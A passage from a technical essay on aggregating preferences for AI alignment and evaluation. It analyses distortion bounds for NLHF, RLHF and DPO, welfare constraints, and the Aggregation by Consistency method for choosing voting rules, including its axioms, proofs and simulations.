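You can't tell from the rankings which option has the higher total utility, because very different utilities can produce the same rankings. If the 51 valued a at 1 and b at 0, and the 49 valued a at 0.49 and b at 0.51, the ballots would be the same, but a's total utility would be 75.01 and b's only 24.99. No rule that uses only the ballots can choose correctly in both cases.

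A rule can still limit how far its choice falls short of the best option. Its *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the option it selects, over all utilities that fit the rankings. With these 100 ballots, the ratio can approach 2.92 for a and 3.08 for b, so a is slightly safer. Flipping a coin is safer than choosing either one outright, because its expected welfare is always 50 and neither option's welfare can exceed 75.5, so the ratio never exceeds 1.51.

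Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006. With more than two items, it can oddly favour plurality over Borda and Condorcet-consistent rules. Suppose three evaluators rank four items a x b c, b x c a and c x a b. Borda picks x, as does every Condorcet-consistent rule, because x beats each other item by two to one. But if each evaluator values their first choice at 1 and everything else at 0, x has no welfare, so the ratio is infinite. With n evaluators and m items, plurality's distortion is at most m². The plurality winner has at least n/m first places, each worth at least 1/m, so its welfare is at least n/m², and no item's welfare can exceed n.

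On the 55-evaluator profile, the worst-case ratio is 7.0 for A, 9.3 for B, 11.6 for D, 12.7 for C and 16 for E. This criterion therefore chooses A, which 37 evaluators rank last, and rates E, the Condorcet winner, as the worst choice. E rates worst because it has the fewest first places, and only a first place guarantees any utility, since an evaluator might value their second choice at nothing. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call some of the framework's prescriptions unnatural. They report that plurality has the lowest possible order of distortion for a rule without randomness, even though few social choice theorists favour it.

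### Noisy choices reveal some intensity

Gölz and colleagues get more reasonable results by assuming that people choose with some randomness. They apply distortion to the training of language models, where users compare pairs of responses. In their model:

1. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible response to a prompt. These utilities can differ between users in any way.
2. Each user compares one or more randomly drawn pairs, and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function. A larger β means more consistent choices.
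3. The training method sees only the comparisons and returns a *policy*, which gives each response a probability.
4. The method's distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility of its policy, in the worst population and with unlimited data.

In this model, people who barely prefer a often choose b, so the comparisons reflect how strong people's preferences are. At β = 4.6, a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. In the example with 100 people, a then wins 27% of comparisons, so a majority vote over the comparisons correctly picks b. a would win a majority only if β were above about 196.

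Some information is still missing because the logistic curve isn't a straight line. It is steepest at the centre, where its slope is 1/4, and then flattens, so one strong preference moves the win rate less than many weak ones with the same total. For example, suppose 19% of users value response a at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At β = 4.6 every pair splits almost exactly 50–50, and a slight adjustment to the shares makes it exact. No method that sees one comparison per user can then tell which response is a, although a's average utility is 2.3 times that of any other. By making the weak preferences weaker still, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

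D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is 2.34 at β = 4.6 and close to β/2 for large β.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this limit. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy. Without further constraints, this is the maximal lotteries rule. The proof is short. Let U be the average utility of the NLHF policy and U* that of the best policy. For utilities between 0 and 1, the curve lies between straight lines with slopes 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, which implies that

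NLHF's win rate against the best policy − ½ ≤ β(U/4 − ℓU*).

The left side is at least zero, because NLHF wins at least half the time against any policy. So U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons and trains the policy to score highly on it. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model but has the same distortion in this analysis. Without a constraint on the policy, both choose the Borda winner. The proof for Borda uses the straight-line bounds twice, so it guarantees only a distortion of at most D², or 5.5 at β = 4.6.

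| Method | Distortion without a constraint | Distortion when the policy must stay near a reference |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | D, about β/2 | D, about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

To limit how much training changes a model, developers usually penalise the policy for its Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from those of a reference model. Gölz and colleagues replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, and show that the two versions yield the same policies for suitable settings.

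The limit can make RLHF much worse. Suppose that β = 4.6 and that 96% of users value response a at 0.22, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 4% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Suppose also that almost every comparison involves c. Response b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6% of the time, so RLHF gives b a higher score than a. This would be harmless if the policy could choose c, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never produces c, the limit prevents the policy from choosing it, and RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b. The average utility of a is 0.21, about five times that of b, which is 0.04. This ratio grows exponentially as β rises.

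NLHF avoids this because it compares its policy directly with every other policy within the limit. RLHF's single scale of scores can't fit all three win rates, so it fits the common comparisons with c more closely than the rare ones between a and b. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, even for a fixed β, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

These ratios compare each method with the best policy within the limit, so they leave out any utility lost to the limit itself. In the example, losing c, which has an average utility of 0.96, doesn't count against any method. The exponential result also requires that the responses users compare be distributed differently from those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions match.

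### Worst cases and typical cases

NLHF's guarantee of 2.34 and RLHF's larger bounds describe the populations on which each method does worst. They don't show that NLHF usually loses more than half the available welfare, or that RLHF does worse than NLHF on ordinary data. The argument for using them anyway is that calculating an average requires assumptions about how common each population is, and nobody has data on that. For the 100 ballots, if each person's utility for their favourite is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, a has an expected welfare of 50.5 and b has 49.5. Choosing the majority's favourite is then better than flipping a coin, but a different assumption could reverse that result.

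A guarantee can also depend on how much people agree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure disagreement by how much utility people lose, on average, when they all get the best shared policy instead of their individual favourites. They prove that, with unlimited data, learning from comparisons adds a further loss of at most D − 1 times this amount. At β = 4.6, if people lose 0.05 on average from sharing a policy, NLHF loses at most another 0.07. When everyone has the same favourite and the policy can choose it, the bound is zero.

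They also tested methods on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. For the group that fared worst under NLHF, the best single policy gave on average 1.28 times as much welfare as NLHF. Their method, which adapts to the groups a user belongs to, reduced this ratio to 1.08. Both figures are encouraging, but four coffees are a small test, and simulated comparisons can't show how real choices depart from the assumed model.

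### Whose utilities, and on what scale

Adding utilities assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, but people's choices can't reveal whether it does. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if a society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, its welfare must be a weighted sum of their utilities. This theorem is sometimes offered as a defence of adding utilities, but it doesn't supply the weights, and choosing them is the same problem as choosing a scale for each person's utility.

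A better reply is that some conclusions hold for a wide range of scales. In the example with 100 people, the 51 gain 0.02 each from a, or 1.02 in total, while the 49 gain 49 in total from b. Option b is better unless each of the 51 counts at least 48 times as much as each of the 49. But on the 55-evaluator profile, Borda's choice, D, leads E by only half a point out of 55, so small differences in scale could reverse the result.

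Estimating utilities from choices also sets their scale, but that scale may not be fair. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β, so a person who answers carelessly looks the same as one with weak preferences. The careless respondent's comparisons then carry less weight, even if the outcome matters a great deal to them.

Asking people directly for their utilities gives them an incentive to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that even RLHF has this problem when choices are noisy. Participants can pull the model towards their own preferences by answering as if those preferences were stronger than they are. If everyone's answers are deterministic, nobody can exaggerate in this way, but the answers also contain no information about intensity.

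### Total welfare and the worst off

A response with a high total utility can still leave some people badly off. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but *Nash welfare*, the product of the utilities, ranks the first response higher because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

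Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to train for such goals. They describe each response by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. A model's *impact* is a vector of how far its choices move each feature, on average, compared with choosing at random. To get a person's welfare, they multiply each entry in this vector by the person's weight for that feature and add up the results. The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so maximising total welfare is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Guaranteeing each person a minimum welfare adds one linear constraint per person. The solution is then the same as maximising a weighted total, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

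The organiser can set the minimum in several ways, such as requiring that nobody do worse than under a model that chooses at random. Another is the *max-min* goal, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. In the example with 100 people, both require a coin flip. Choosing b would raise the total by 23.99 over the coin flip, but it would leave each of the 51 people 0.01 worse off, and a strict minimum of zero forbids even that small loss.

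Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a constraint called *public spirit*, which avoids giving up a large average gain to prevent a small loss. It requires that (1 − γ) times a person's loss not exceed γ times the average gain, where γ is between 0 and 1. A higher γ means people must accept larger personal losses for the same social gain. In the example, the loss is 0.01 and the average gain is 0.24, so any γ above about 0.04 allows b. A third constraint limits how much everyone else may lose to accommodate one person.

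They applied these ideas to data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. For the responses, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators. Some annotators did worse than under random choice, whether the model maximised total welfare, used RLHF, or answered each question as a randomly drawn annotator would. Minimum welfare levels removed these harms but lowered the average, and a small number of annotators accounted for most of the drop. These results depend on the estimated utilities. Each annotator's weights come from a Bradley-Terry fit to their own answers, so consistent annotators tend to get larger weights and, unless the weights are rescaled, more influence on total welfare.

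Protecting the worst off also takes more information than most training data contain, because with one comparison per person, indifference looks the same as an even split between opposing camps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, and so to optimise any welfare function. Someone still has to choose that function, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and minimum levels gains power. They argue that the choice of who labels the data already sets the weights in RLHF, and that explicit weights are at least easier to contest.

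## Choosing the rule whose results agree across random halves

Aggregation by Consistency (AbC), which Berker and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, chooses the candidate rule whose ranking would change least if a second set of evaluators ranked the same items. It doesn't need utilities or a noise model. Some conferences have tested their peer review in a similar way, by giving the same papers to two panels and treating disagreement as a sign of arbitrary decisions. An organiser usually has only one set of evaluators, so AbC splits it at random and treats the two groups as separate panels.

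### The procedure

1. Flip a fair coin for each evaluator to decide which of two groups the evaluator joins.
2. Apply each candidate rule to the two groups separately.
3. For each rule, measure the distance between its two rankings.
4. Repeat with new random splits and average each rule's distances.
5. Return the rule with the lowest average.

With unlimited splits, this gives

AbC(F, σ) = the f in F that minimises E[ KT( f(σ⁽¹⁾), f(σ⁽²⁾) ) ],

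where σ⁽¹⁾ and σ⁽²⁾ are the two groups' rankings, KT is the Kendall tau distance with ties, and E is the average over all possible splits. Because of the coin flips, the halves are only roughly equal. If one group is empty, AbC treats every rule as tying all the items there, so that split doesn't favour any rule.

A pair tied in either ranking adds half a point to the distance, so a rule that always ties everything scores half the maximum distance instead of zero. Breaking the tie with a separate coin flip in each group would also add half a point on average, so a rule neither gains nor loses by breaking ties at random.

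Penalizing disagreement between the halves doesn't exclude a rule that ignores the evaluators and lists the items alphabetically, because its results would always agree. Berker and colleagues avoid such rules by considering only neutral and anonymous ones. They compare this to the standard statistical idea of choosing the unbiased estimator with the lowest variance. The variance of an estimate is half the expected squared difference between two independent copies of it, so the unbiased estimator whose copies differ least is also the most accurate. Neutrality and anonymity take the place of unbiasedness here, but a rule can have both and still be consistently wrong.

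### What makes two halves disagree

For positional scoring rules, a short calculation shows where the disagreement comes from. Take two items x and y. Let dᵢ be the number of points by which evaluator i's ranking puts x ahead of y, negative if x is behind, and let T be the sum of the dᵢ over all evaluators. Suppose T is positive. If x leads by L points in the first group, it leads by T − L in the second, so the groups disagree when L is below 0 or above T. These two cases are equally likely. L has mean T/2 and variance Σdᵢ²/4, and with many evaluators it is roughly normal. The expected charge for the pair, including the half-points for ties, is therefore about

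2Φ(−T / √Σdᵢ²),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The fraction T / √Σdᵢ² is a signal-to-noise ratio. Replacing every evaluator with four copies doubles the ratio, so with enough evaluators the expected charge approaches zero for any pair that the rule separates on the full profile.

The charge behaves differently when the rule ties two items, x and y, on the full profile. If some evaluators give x more points and others give y more, a lead for x in one group means an equal lead for y in the other, so the charge approaches 1 as the number of evaluators grows. If every evaluator gives x and y equal points, both groups tie the pair and the charge is exactly ½.

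### Plurality against veto

Berker and colleagues illustrate AbC with 3k evaluators and three items, where k is at least 2. Of the evaluators, k rank the items a b c, k rank them a c b and k rank them b c a. The candidate rules are plurality and veto.

Under plurality, a has 2k first places, b has k and c has none. Both groups therefore put a above c unless all 2k evaluators who rank a first land in the same group, which has probability 2/2²ᵏ and costs half a point. Similarly, both put b above c unless all k evaluators who rank b first land together, with probability 2/2ᵏ. The pair a and b costs at most 1. Plurality's expected disagreement is thus at most

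1 + 1/2²ᵏ + 1/2ᵏ,

which is 1.3125 for k = 2 and lower for larger k.

Under veto, each item has k last places. If a has fewer last places than b in one group, it must have more in the other, so the groups either disagree about the pair or both rank the two items as tied. The same holds for the other two pairs. Each pair adds at least ½ to the disagreement, at least 1.5 in total, so AbC picks plurality.

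These bounds are enough to settle the choice, but the exact values are much further apart.

| k | Evaluators | Plurality | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.77 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.07 | 2.74 |
| 100 | 300 | Below 0.001 | 2.92 |

Berker and colleagues note in their conference slides that, as k grows, plurality's disagreement tends to 0 and veto's tends to 3. With many evaluators, exact ties within a group become rare, so veto returns opposite rankings for the two groups. Veto's disagreement is then twice that of a rule that always ties all the alternatives.

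Veto does much better on the 55-evaluator profile. The expected disagreement is about 3.5 for plurality, 2.0 for Borda and 1.5 for veto, so AbC would choose veto from these three. Nobody ranks C, D or E last, so veto ties them in nearly every split. The three pairs among them add 1.5 to veto's expected disagreement, and the other seven pairs add almost nothing. Borda's expected disagreement is 0.84 on D and E and 0.67 on B and C, because it separates pairs that are nearly level.

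This result depends on the penalty for a tie. If the penalty were more than about two-thirds of a point, AbC would choose Borda, which elects D. Half a point is a natural penalty for the reason given above, but an organiser who needs a single winner may want a larger one.

### Reversed and shuffled rankings

Berker and colleagues also judge pickers by how their choices change when the profile changes. Their first axiom, *reversal symmetry*, requires that if every evaluator's ranking is reversed, the picker chooses the reverse of the rule it originally chose, provided the reverse of every candidate rule is also a candidate. The reverse of a scoring vector (s₁, …, sₘ) is (1 − sₘ, …, 1 − s₁), so plurality and veto are each other's reverse, and Borda is its own.

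AbC satisfies this axiom. When both the rule and the rankings are reversed, an item that scored t points from n evaluators now scores n − t, so the output is reversed too. Reversing both groups' outputs leaves the distance between them unchanged. AbC would therefore pick plurality if all 55 evaluators reversed their rankings.

The second axiom concerns positions that carry no information. *Shuffling* a set of positions in a profile means making many copies of each evaluator's ranking and dividing them equally among all possible orders of the items in those positions. For example, shuffling the first two positions of a b c could produce three copies of a b c and three of b a c. *Plurality-shuffling consistency* covers the case where every position except the first is shuffled. If plurality is on a finite list of positional scoring rules and gives a ranking without ties, the picker must choose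 plurality alone once there are enough copies.

AbC satisfies this axiom too. With three items and the scoring vector (1, s, 0), the lead T of one item over another after the shuffle is 1 − s/2 times its lead under plurality, while Σdᵢ² is at least 1 − s + s²/2 times its value under plurality. The square of 1 − s/2 is 1 − s + s²/4, which is less than 1 − s + s²/2 whenever s is positive, so points for second place always lower the signal-to-noise ratio. Berker and colleagues prove the general case with bounds on binomial tails.

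These results make up most of their Theorem 1, which also states that no welfare-maximising picker satisfies plurality-shuffling consistency. This is because every positional scoring rule returns the same ranking on such a shuffled profile. The shuffled positions give each item an equal share of the remaining points, so an item's total score is a constant plus a positive multiple of the number of times it is ranked first. A welfare-maximising picker scores rules only by their outputs, so it can't distinguish plurality from the other rules. The argument also holds under the broader definition in the conference slides, where the utility can depend on the whole profile and not just on a sum over evaluators.

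### Why the choice matters when the rankings are the same

Berker and colleagues argue that the picker's choice can matter even when every scoring rule returns the same ranking, mainly because an organiser may commit to the chosen rule for later rounds. Those rounds will probably resemble the shuffled profile without matching it exactly, and the rules can then give different results.

For example, suppose 90 evaluators rank three items. Forty put a first, 30 put b first and 20 put c first, and each group splits evenly between the two orders of the other items. Plurality, Borda and veto all rank the items a, b, c. But the expected charge for the pair a and b across random halves is 0.24 under plurality, 0.28 under Borda and 0.50 under veto. In a new round with the same underlying opinions, veto would be much more likely than plurality to put b above a by chance.

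This answer works only if there will be later rounds with the same source of information. For someone who needs one ranking from one profile, the axiom's only benefit is less computation, as Berker and colleagues point out. Plurality needs only the first place on each ballot, while other scoring rules may need the whole ballot. The numbers also suggest that the practical difference between plurality and Borda can be small even when the second and third positions are pure noise.

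### Two impossibility results

*Union consistency* is the counterpart of reinforcement for pickers. If a picker's choices for two separate groups of evaluators have some rules in common, its choice for the merged group must be exactly those rules. AbC fails this axiom, and the last part of Theorem 1 shows that no anonymous picker can combine it with reversal symmetry and plurality-shuffling consistency. The proof takes plurality and veto as the candidates:

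1. In the first group, two evaluators rank a b c and one ranks b a c. In the second, two rank c b a and one ranks b c a.
2. Shuffle the second and third positions in both groups. With enough copies, plurality-shuffling consistency requires the picker to choose plurality alone for each group.
3. Merge the two shuffled groups. All six possible rankings now appear equally often, so the merged profile is its own reverse.
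4. By reversal symmetry, the picker must choose both plurality and veto or neither. It has to choose something, so it returns both. Union consistency requires plurality alone.

I don't think AbC's failure to satisfy union consistency counts for much against it. Berker and colleagues observe that any sensible rule is appropriate for a single evaluator, since it can return that evaluator's ranking. If a picker therefore returns all the candidate rules for every single evaluator, as AbC does, union consistency would require it to return all of them for two evaluators and, by repetition, for any number of evaluators, so it could never choose between rules.

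Theorem 2 identifies which properties of the candidate rules carry over to the combined rule. AbC preserves anonymity and neutrality. Like every picker, it also preserves Condorcet consistency and the stronger Smith criterion, which requires the top item to come from the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. However, no anonymous picker with reversal symmetry can preserve monotonicity. The proof uses ten evaluators, again with plurality and veto as the candidate rules.

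| Evaluators | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c d | b a c d |
| 1 | d c a b | d c b a |
| 1 | d c a b | d c a b |
| 1 | b a c d | b a c d |
| 3 | c a b d | c a b d |
| 3 | d b a c | d b a c |

The first two evaluators move b up one place, past a, and nothing else changes. Reversing all ten original rankings gives the same collection of rankings as in the last column. A picker with reversal symmetry that returns a single rule must therefore pick veto on one profile and plurality on the other.

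Suppose it uses veto before the change. The items a, b, c and d have 0, 2, 3 and 5 last places, so the result is a b c d. Afterwards it uses plurality, and a, b, c and d have 0, 2, 3 and 5 first places, so the result is d c b a. b fell from second to third even though two evaluators moved it up.

Suppose instead that the rule-picking rule uses plurality before the change and veto after it. Before the change, d is first, c is second, and a and b tie for third. After it, a and b tie for first, followed by c and then d. Reversing the change moves a up in two rankings, but a falls from joint first to joint third. The rule-picking rule therefore violates monotonicity in both cases, although plurality and veto are each monotone.

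AbC takes the first route, because its expected disagreement on the original profile is lower for veto (1.89) than for plurality (2.26). This failure seems more serious than the first, because a developer whose model did better on two tasks would have reason to complain if the model then dropped a place. Berker and colleagues' simulations suggest that such cases are rare in practice, however. Running AbC on an earlier round's rankings avoids the problem.

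### Searching all scoring rules

With a short list of candidates that are quick to compute, AbC can try each one. Berker and colleagues also want to choose from all positional scoring rules, which are infinite in number. They prove that even a simple version of this search is NP-complete: deciding whether some scoring vector produces the same ranking, without ties, for two equal groups of evaluators. A proposed vector is easy to check, but the problem is NP-hard, like finding a Kemeny ranking.

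The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about scoring vectors. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which involves at most three variables. The translation works as follows:

1. The gap g between the points for two neighbouring positions stands for one variable.
2. For each variable, the construction adds two items on which the groups agree only if (1 − (q + 2)g)(1 − 7(q + 2)g) > 0, where q is the number of positions. The gap must then be either below 1/(7(q + 2)), which stands for false, or above 1/(q + 2), which stands for true.
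3. For each clause, it adds two more items. The first group always puts one of them ahead, and the second group agrees only if the gaps represent values that satisfy the clause.

A perfectly consistent scoring vector therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. This also means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a disagreement within any fixed factor of the lowest possible, because it would have to find a vector with zero disagreement whenever one exists.

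Berker and colleagues approximate AbC by sampling, usually with ten random splits. They report that more splits gave qualitatively identical results, but leave open how many are enough in general. Ten splits can miss small differences. If a rule's results on the two halves disagree in 5% of splits, a sample of ten will show no disagreement about 60% of the time.

The search over scoring vectors uses *simulated annealing*, a method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. It starts once from each of the other scoring rules under test and runs for 500 steps. Each step changes one entry of the vector, keeping the entries in non-increasing order, and recomputes the average disagreement on the same splits. The search always accepts an improvement. It is more likely to accept a worse vector early in the search and when the difference is small.

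This search can change the answer substantially in the 55-evaluator profile. The vector (1, 1, 1, ½, 0) has an expected disagreement of only about 0.1, compared with 1.5 for veto. It gives E 55 points, D 50, C 38, B 31.5 and A 18, which is the Kemeny ranking. Adding this vector to plurality, Borda and veto would turn a three-way tie for first into a win for E. The vector is so consistent partly because it ignores the order of each evaluator's top three, where D and E mostly compete. Only the ten evaluators who rank C B E D A give D and E different scores, and all ten favour E.

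Raising the fourth entry from ½ to 0.9 lowers the disagreement further, to about 0.02. At exactly 1, the vector becomes veto and the disagreement jumps to 1.5. Such jumps are one reason to search with random changes instead of gradient descent. Berker and colleagues mention stochastic gradient descent as another option in their slides, but it would need a smooth approximation of the disagreement.

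### Partial rankings

Evaluators often rank only some of the items, as when each reviewer reads ten proposals out of hundreds. A random split may then leave nearly all of an item's rankings in one group. The other group has little information about that item, so a difference in where the rule places it is not good evidence against the rule.

Berker and colleagues therefore give each item a weight that depends on how evenly the split divides its rankings:

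w = (γᵐ − 1) / (γ^(t/2) − 1)

Here t is the total number of rankings that include the item, m is the number in whichever group has fewer of them, and γ is a constant, which they set to 2. If the two groups put a pair of items in opposite orders, the pair adds the product of the two items' weights to the distance instead of 1. For an item with ten rankings, the weights are:

| Split of the ten rankings | Weight |
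|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.23 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.03 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 |

The weights fall steeply as splits become less even. Two items that both split 4 and 6 count less than a quarter as much as two that split evenly, although 4 and 6 is the most common outcome for ten coin flips. A value of γ closer to 1 would make the decline more gradual, with the weight approaching m divided by t/2. An item with an odd number of rankings never gets full weight. The largest possible distance depends on the weights and so varies between splits, so Berker and colleagues divide each distance by the maximum for that split before averaging.

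### Scores and other outputs

When evaluators give scores, an organiser can convert them into rankings or let AbC choose directly among ways to combine scores, such as the mean, median or maximum. For the second option, Berker and colleagues split each item's scores into two equal groups, leaving out one score at random if the number is odd. AbC then uses each candidate method to combine the scores in each group and compares the two resulting rankings of the items.

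Splitting each item's scores at random is a different test from splitting the evaluators. A harsh reviewer's scores for two proposals can land in different groups, so neither group represents a panel that might have reviewed everything. This method has the advantage of giving every item the same number of scores in both groups, which avoids the need for weights.

AbC can also choose among rules that return something other than a ranking, provided there is a way to measure how far apart two outputs are. For a single winner, the simplest measure is whether the two groups elect the same item. For a fixed number of winners, such as the proposals a funder will support, Berker and colleagues use the Jaccard dissimilarity, which is the number of items chosen by exactly one group divided by the number chosen by at least one. If each group selects three proposals and they have two in common, they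 have chosen four in total and differ on two, so the dissimilarity is ½.

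## Whether agreement between halves shows that a rule is good

Psychologists call a test *reliable* if it gives the same person a similar score each time, and *valid* if the score measures what it is supposed to measure. AbC selects for reliability, because it judges a rule only by how well its results agree across random halves of the evaluators, but an organiser usually wants validity as well.

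Under any rule, if the halves return different rankings, they can't both be correct, and their distances from the correct ranking must add up to at least the distance between them. If the halves disagree by 40% of the maximum distance, the half-panel rankings are therefore on average at least 20% of the maximum distance from the correct ranking, whatever that ranking is. Agreement between the halves doesn't set an upper limit on error, because both can make the same mistake.

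### The argument from repeated panels

Berker and colleagues want a stronger link. They point to peer review, clustering, statistics and AI alignment as fields where people already connect consistency with quality. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The evaluators are a random sample from a larger population, so the organiser could have had a different panel.
2. Two random halves of the panel behave like two panels drawn from that population.
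3. The rule whose halves disagree least is therefore the one whose output depends least on who happened to be asked.
4. Among acceptable rules, the one that depends least on who was asked comes closest to the right ranking.

The claim about halves holds for simple averages. If n evaluators give scores with variance σ², the expected squared difference between the averages of two equal halves is 4σ²/n, the same as for two new panels of n/2 evaluators.

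The last step relies on the analogy with minimum-variance unbiased estimators. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, where the bias is the gap between its average value and the true one. The expected squared difference between two independent copies of the estimate is twice the variance and does not depend on the bias, so the conclusion can fail badly when the candidates are biased.

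| Rule | Bias | Variance | Expected squared difference between halves | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| A, with four times the evaluators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, with four times the evaluators | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 9.25 |

Choosing by consistency selects B, although its error is 2.5 times A's. In the first two rows, B's variance is 3 points lower than A's, so B is the worse choice if its bias is above √3, or about 1.7. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it shrinks both variances but not the bias. With four times the evaluators, B is still more consistent, but its error is more than nine times A's.

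### What neutrality and anonymity leave in

AbC uses neutrality and anonymity as substitutes for unbiasedness, but these properties concern labels rather than distance from a true value. For example, a rule that computes Borda counts and then lists the items from lowest to highest is neutral and anonymous. On every split, its rankings of the two halves disagree exactly as much as Borda's do, so the two rules are indistinguishable under AbC.

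Requiring unanimity would remove that rule, but the problem also affects rules that people seriously advocate. Suppose 55,000 evaluators submit the six rankings of the 55-evaluator profile in the same proportions. By the normal approximation, plurality, top-two runoff, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland would each return different rankings for the two halves in fewer than one split in 10,000. They would still elect A, B, C, D and E respectively, so at most one of them can be right about which model is best. Exact AbC would choose instant runoff, and so C, because the closest contest that its result depends on is less close than the closest one under any of the other four rules. An organiser who sampled ten splits would almost certainly see no disagreement for any of the five, so the tie-breaking order would determine which rule is chosen.

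Clustering researchers faced the same difficulty. Clustering algorithms sort unlabelled data into groups, and someone has to choose the number of groups. A common method is to run the algorithm on several samples and keep the number of groups that gives the most stable result. Berker and colleagues cite Ulrike von Luxburg's 2010 survey of this method for the claim that the most consistent model is also the most accurate.

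The theory gives that claim only partial support. In 2006, Shai Ben-David, von Luxburg and Dávid Pál studied algorithms that find the grouping with the lowest cost. They showed that, with enough data, such an algorithm is stable if a single grouping has the lowest cost, and unstable if symmetry in the data makes several groupings equally good. This result doesn't depend on whether the number of groups is correct. For example, if the data form three equal, tight clumps on a line at 0, 2 and 10, an algorithm asked for two groups always merges the clumps at 0 and 2, so it looks perfectly stable even though two is the wrong number. If the clumps are at 0, 5 and 10, the middle one can join either neighbour, so the algorithm looks unstable.

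Von Luxburg's survey also covers more favourable results for algorithms that get stuck in imperfect solutions, as practical ones do. These results depend on how the algorithm starts and on the shape of the data. Positional scoring rules closely resemble the unfavourable case, because with many evaluators the rankings from the two halves disagree only on pairs that the rule ties, or nearly ties, on the full profile.

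An organiser can reply that the list should contain only rules already known to be acceptable. AbC is meant to work this way, so the validity of the result depends on which rules are on the list. An organiser who lists both plurality and Copeland has already accepted that either A or E could be the right winner.

### Simulations with a known answer

To test whether more consistent rules are also more accurate, Berker and colleagues simulated data with a known true ranking. They generated 50 profiles from each of two noise models, Mallows and Plackett-Luce. Each profile had 100 evaluators and 100 items. Each evaluator ranked ten items, and each item appeared in ten rankings. They set the Mallows parameter φ to 0.4 and made each item's Plackett-Luce strength about 1.65 times that of the next item in the true ranking. For each rule, they measured the average disagreement between halves over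 ten random splits, and the distance between the rule's ranking of the full data and the true ranking.

The two measures rose and fell together. Kemeny did best on both for Mallows data, and the Plackett-Luce maximum likelihood rule did best on both for Plackett-Luce data. AbC would therefore have picked the statistically appropriate rule for each data set without requiring anyone to know which model had produced it. This is an advantage over assuming a noise model.

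However, these simulations leave out bias. Under both models, if x truly ranks above y, any ranking with x above y is more probable than the same ranking with the two swapped. So x has a higher expected score than y under every positional scoring rule, and in a large group a majority prefers x to y. With enough evaluators, plurality, veto, Borda and Kemeny would all return the true ranking. The candidate rules differ only in how much noise affects their results, which is the situation where the analogy with unbiased estimators works. The noise was also fairly mild. In the Plackett-Luce data, an evaluator puts two neighbouring items in the right order 62% of the time, and two items ten places apart more than 99% of the time.

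A harder test would give all the evaluators a common bias or include candidate rules that converge on different rankings. The simulations also cover only one setting of each noise model, so the claim in the paper's first version that AbC selects the maximum likelihood rule "when possible" is broader than the evidence. In the abstract of the published version, Berker and colleagues claim only that the experiments on statistical models demonstrate the method's desirable properties.

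The 2024 IJCAI competition, announced in IJCAI's *Challenges and Competitions* (2024), tested AbC against a welfare function instead of a known ranking. Berker and colleagues' entry was one of four winners. They report that it achieved 99.71% of a specialised rival's utility, but a method could score that high and still make many wrong choices, because the runner-up can have almost as much utility as the best candidate. On the 55-evaluator profile, if utility falls in equal steps from first choice to last, electing E instead of D keeps 98.5% of the utility, and even electing B keeps 74%.

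Berker and colleagues also measured how often AbC violates union consistency and monotonicity, the two properties it can't guarantee. They used 500 simulated profiles for each distribution and number of items, with 100 evaluators each, and 1,392 real elections. With at least ten items, violations occurred less than 5% of the time, except for monotonicity when every ranking was equally likely. The monotonicity test was lenient, though. It moved the top item up in 20% to 80% of the rankings and checked whether it stayed on top. An item that already leads and then gains that much support is unlikely to fall even if the rule changes. Moving a middle item up in a few rankings, as in their proof, would be a stricter test.

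### Telescope proposals

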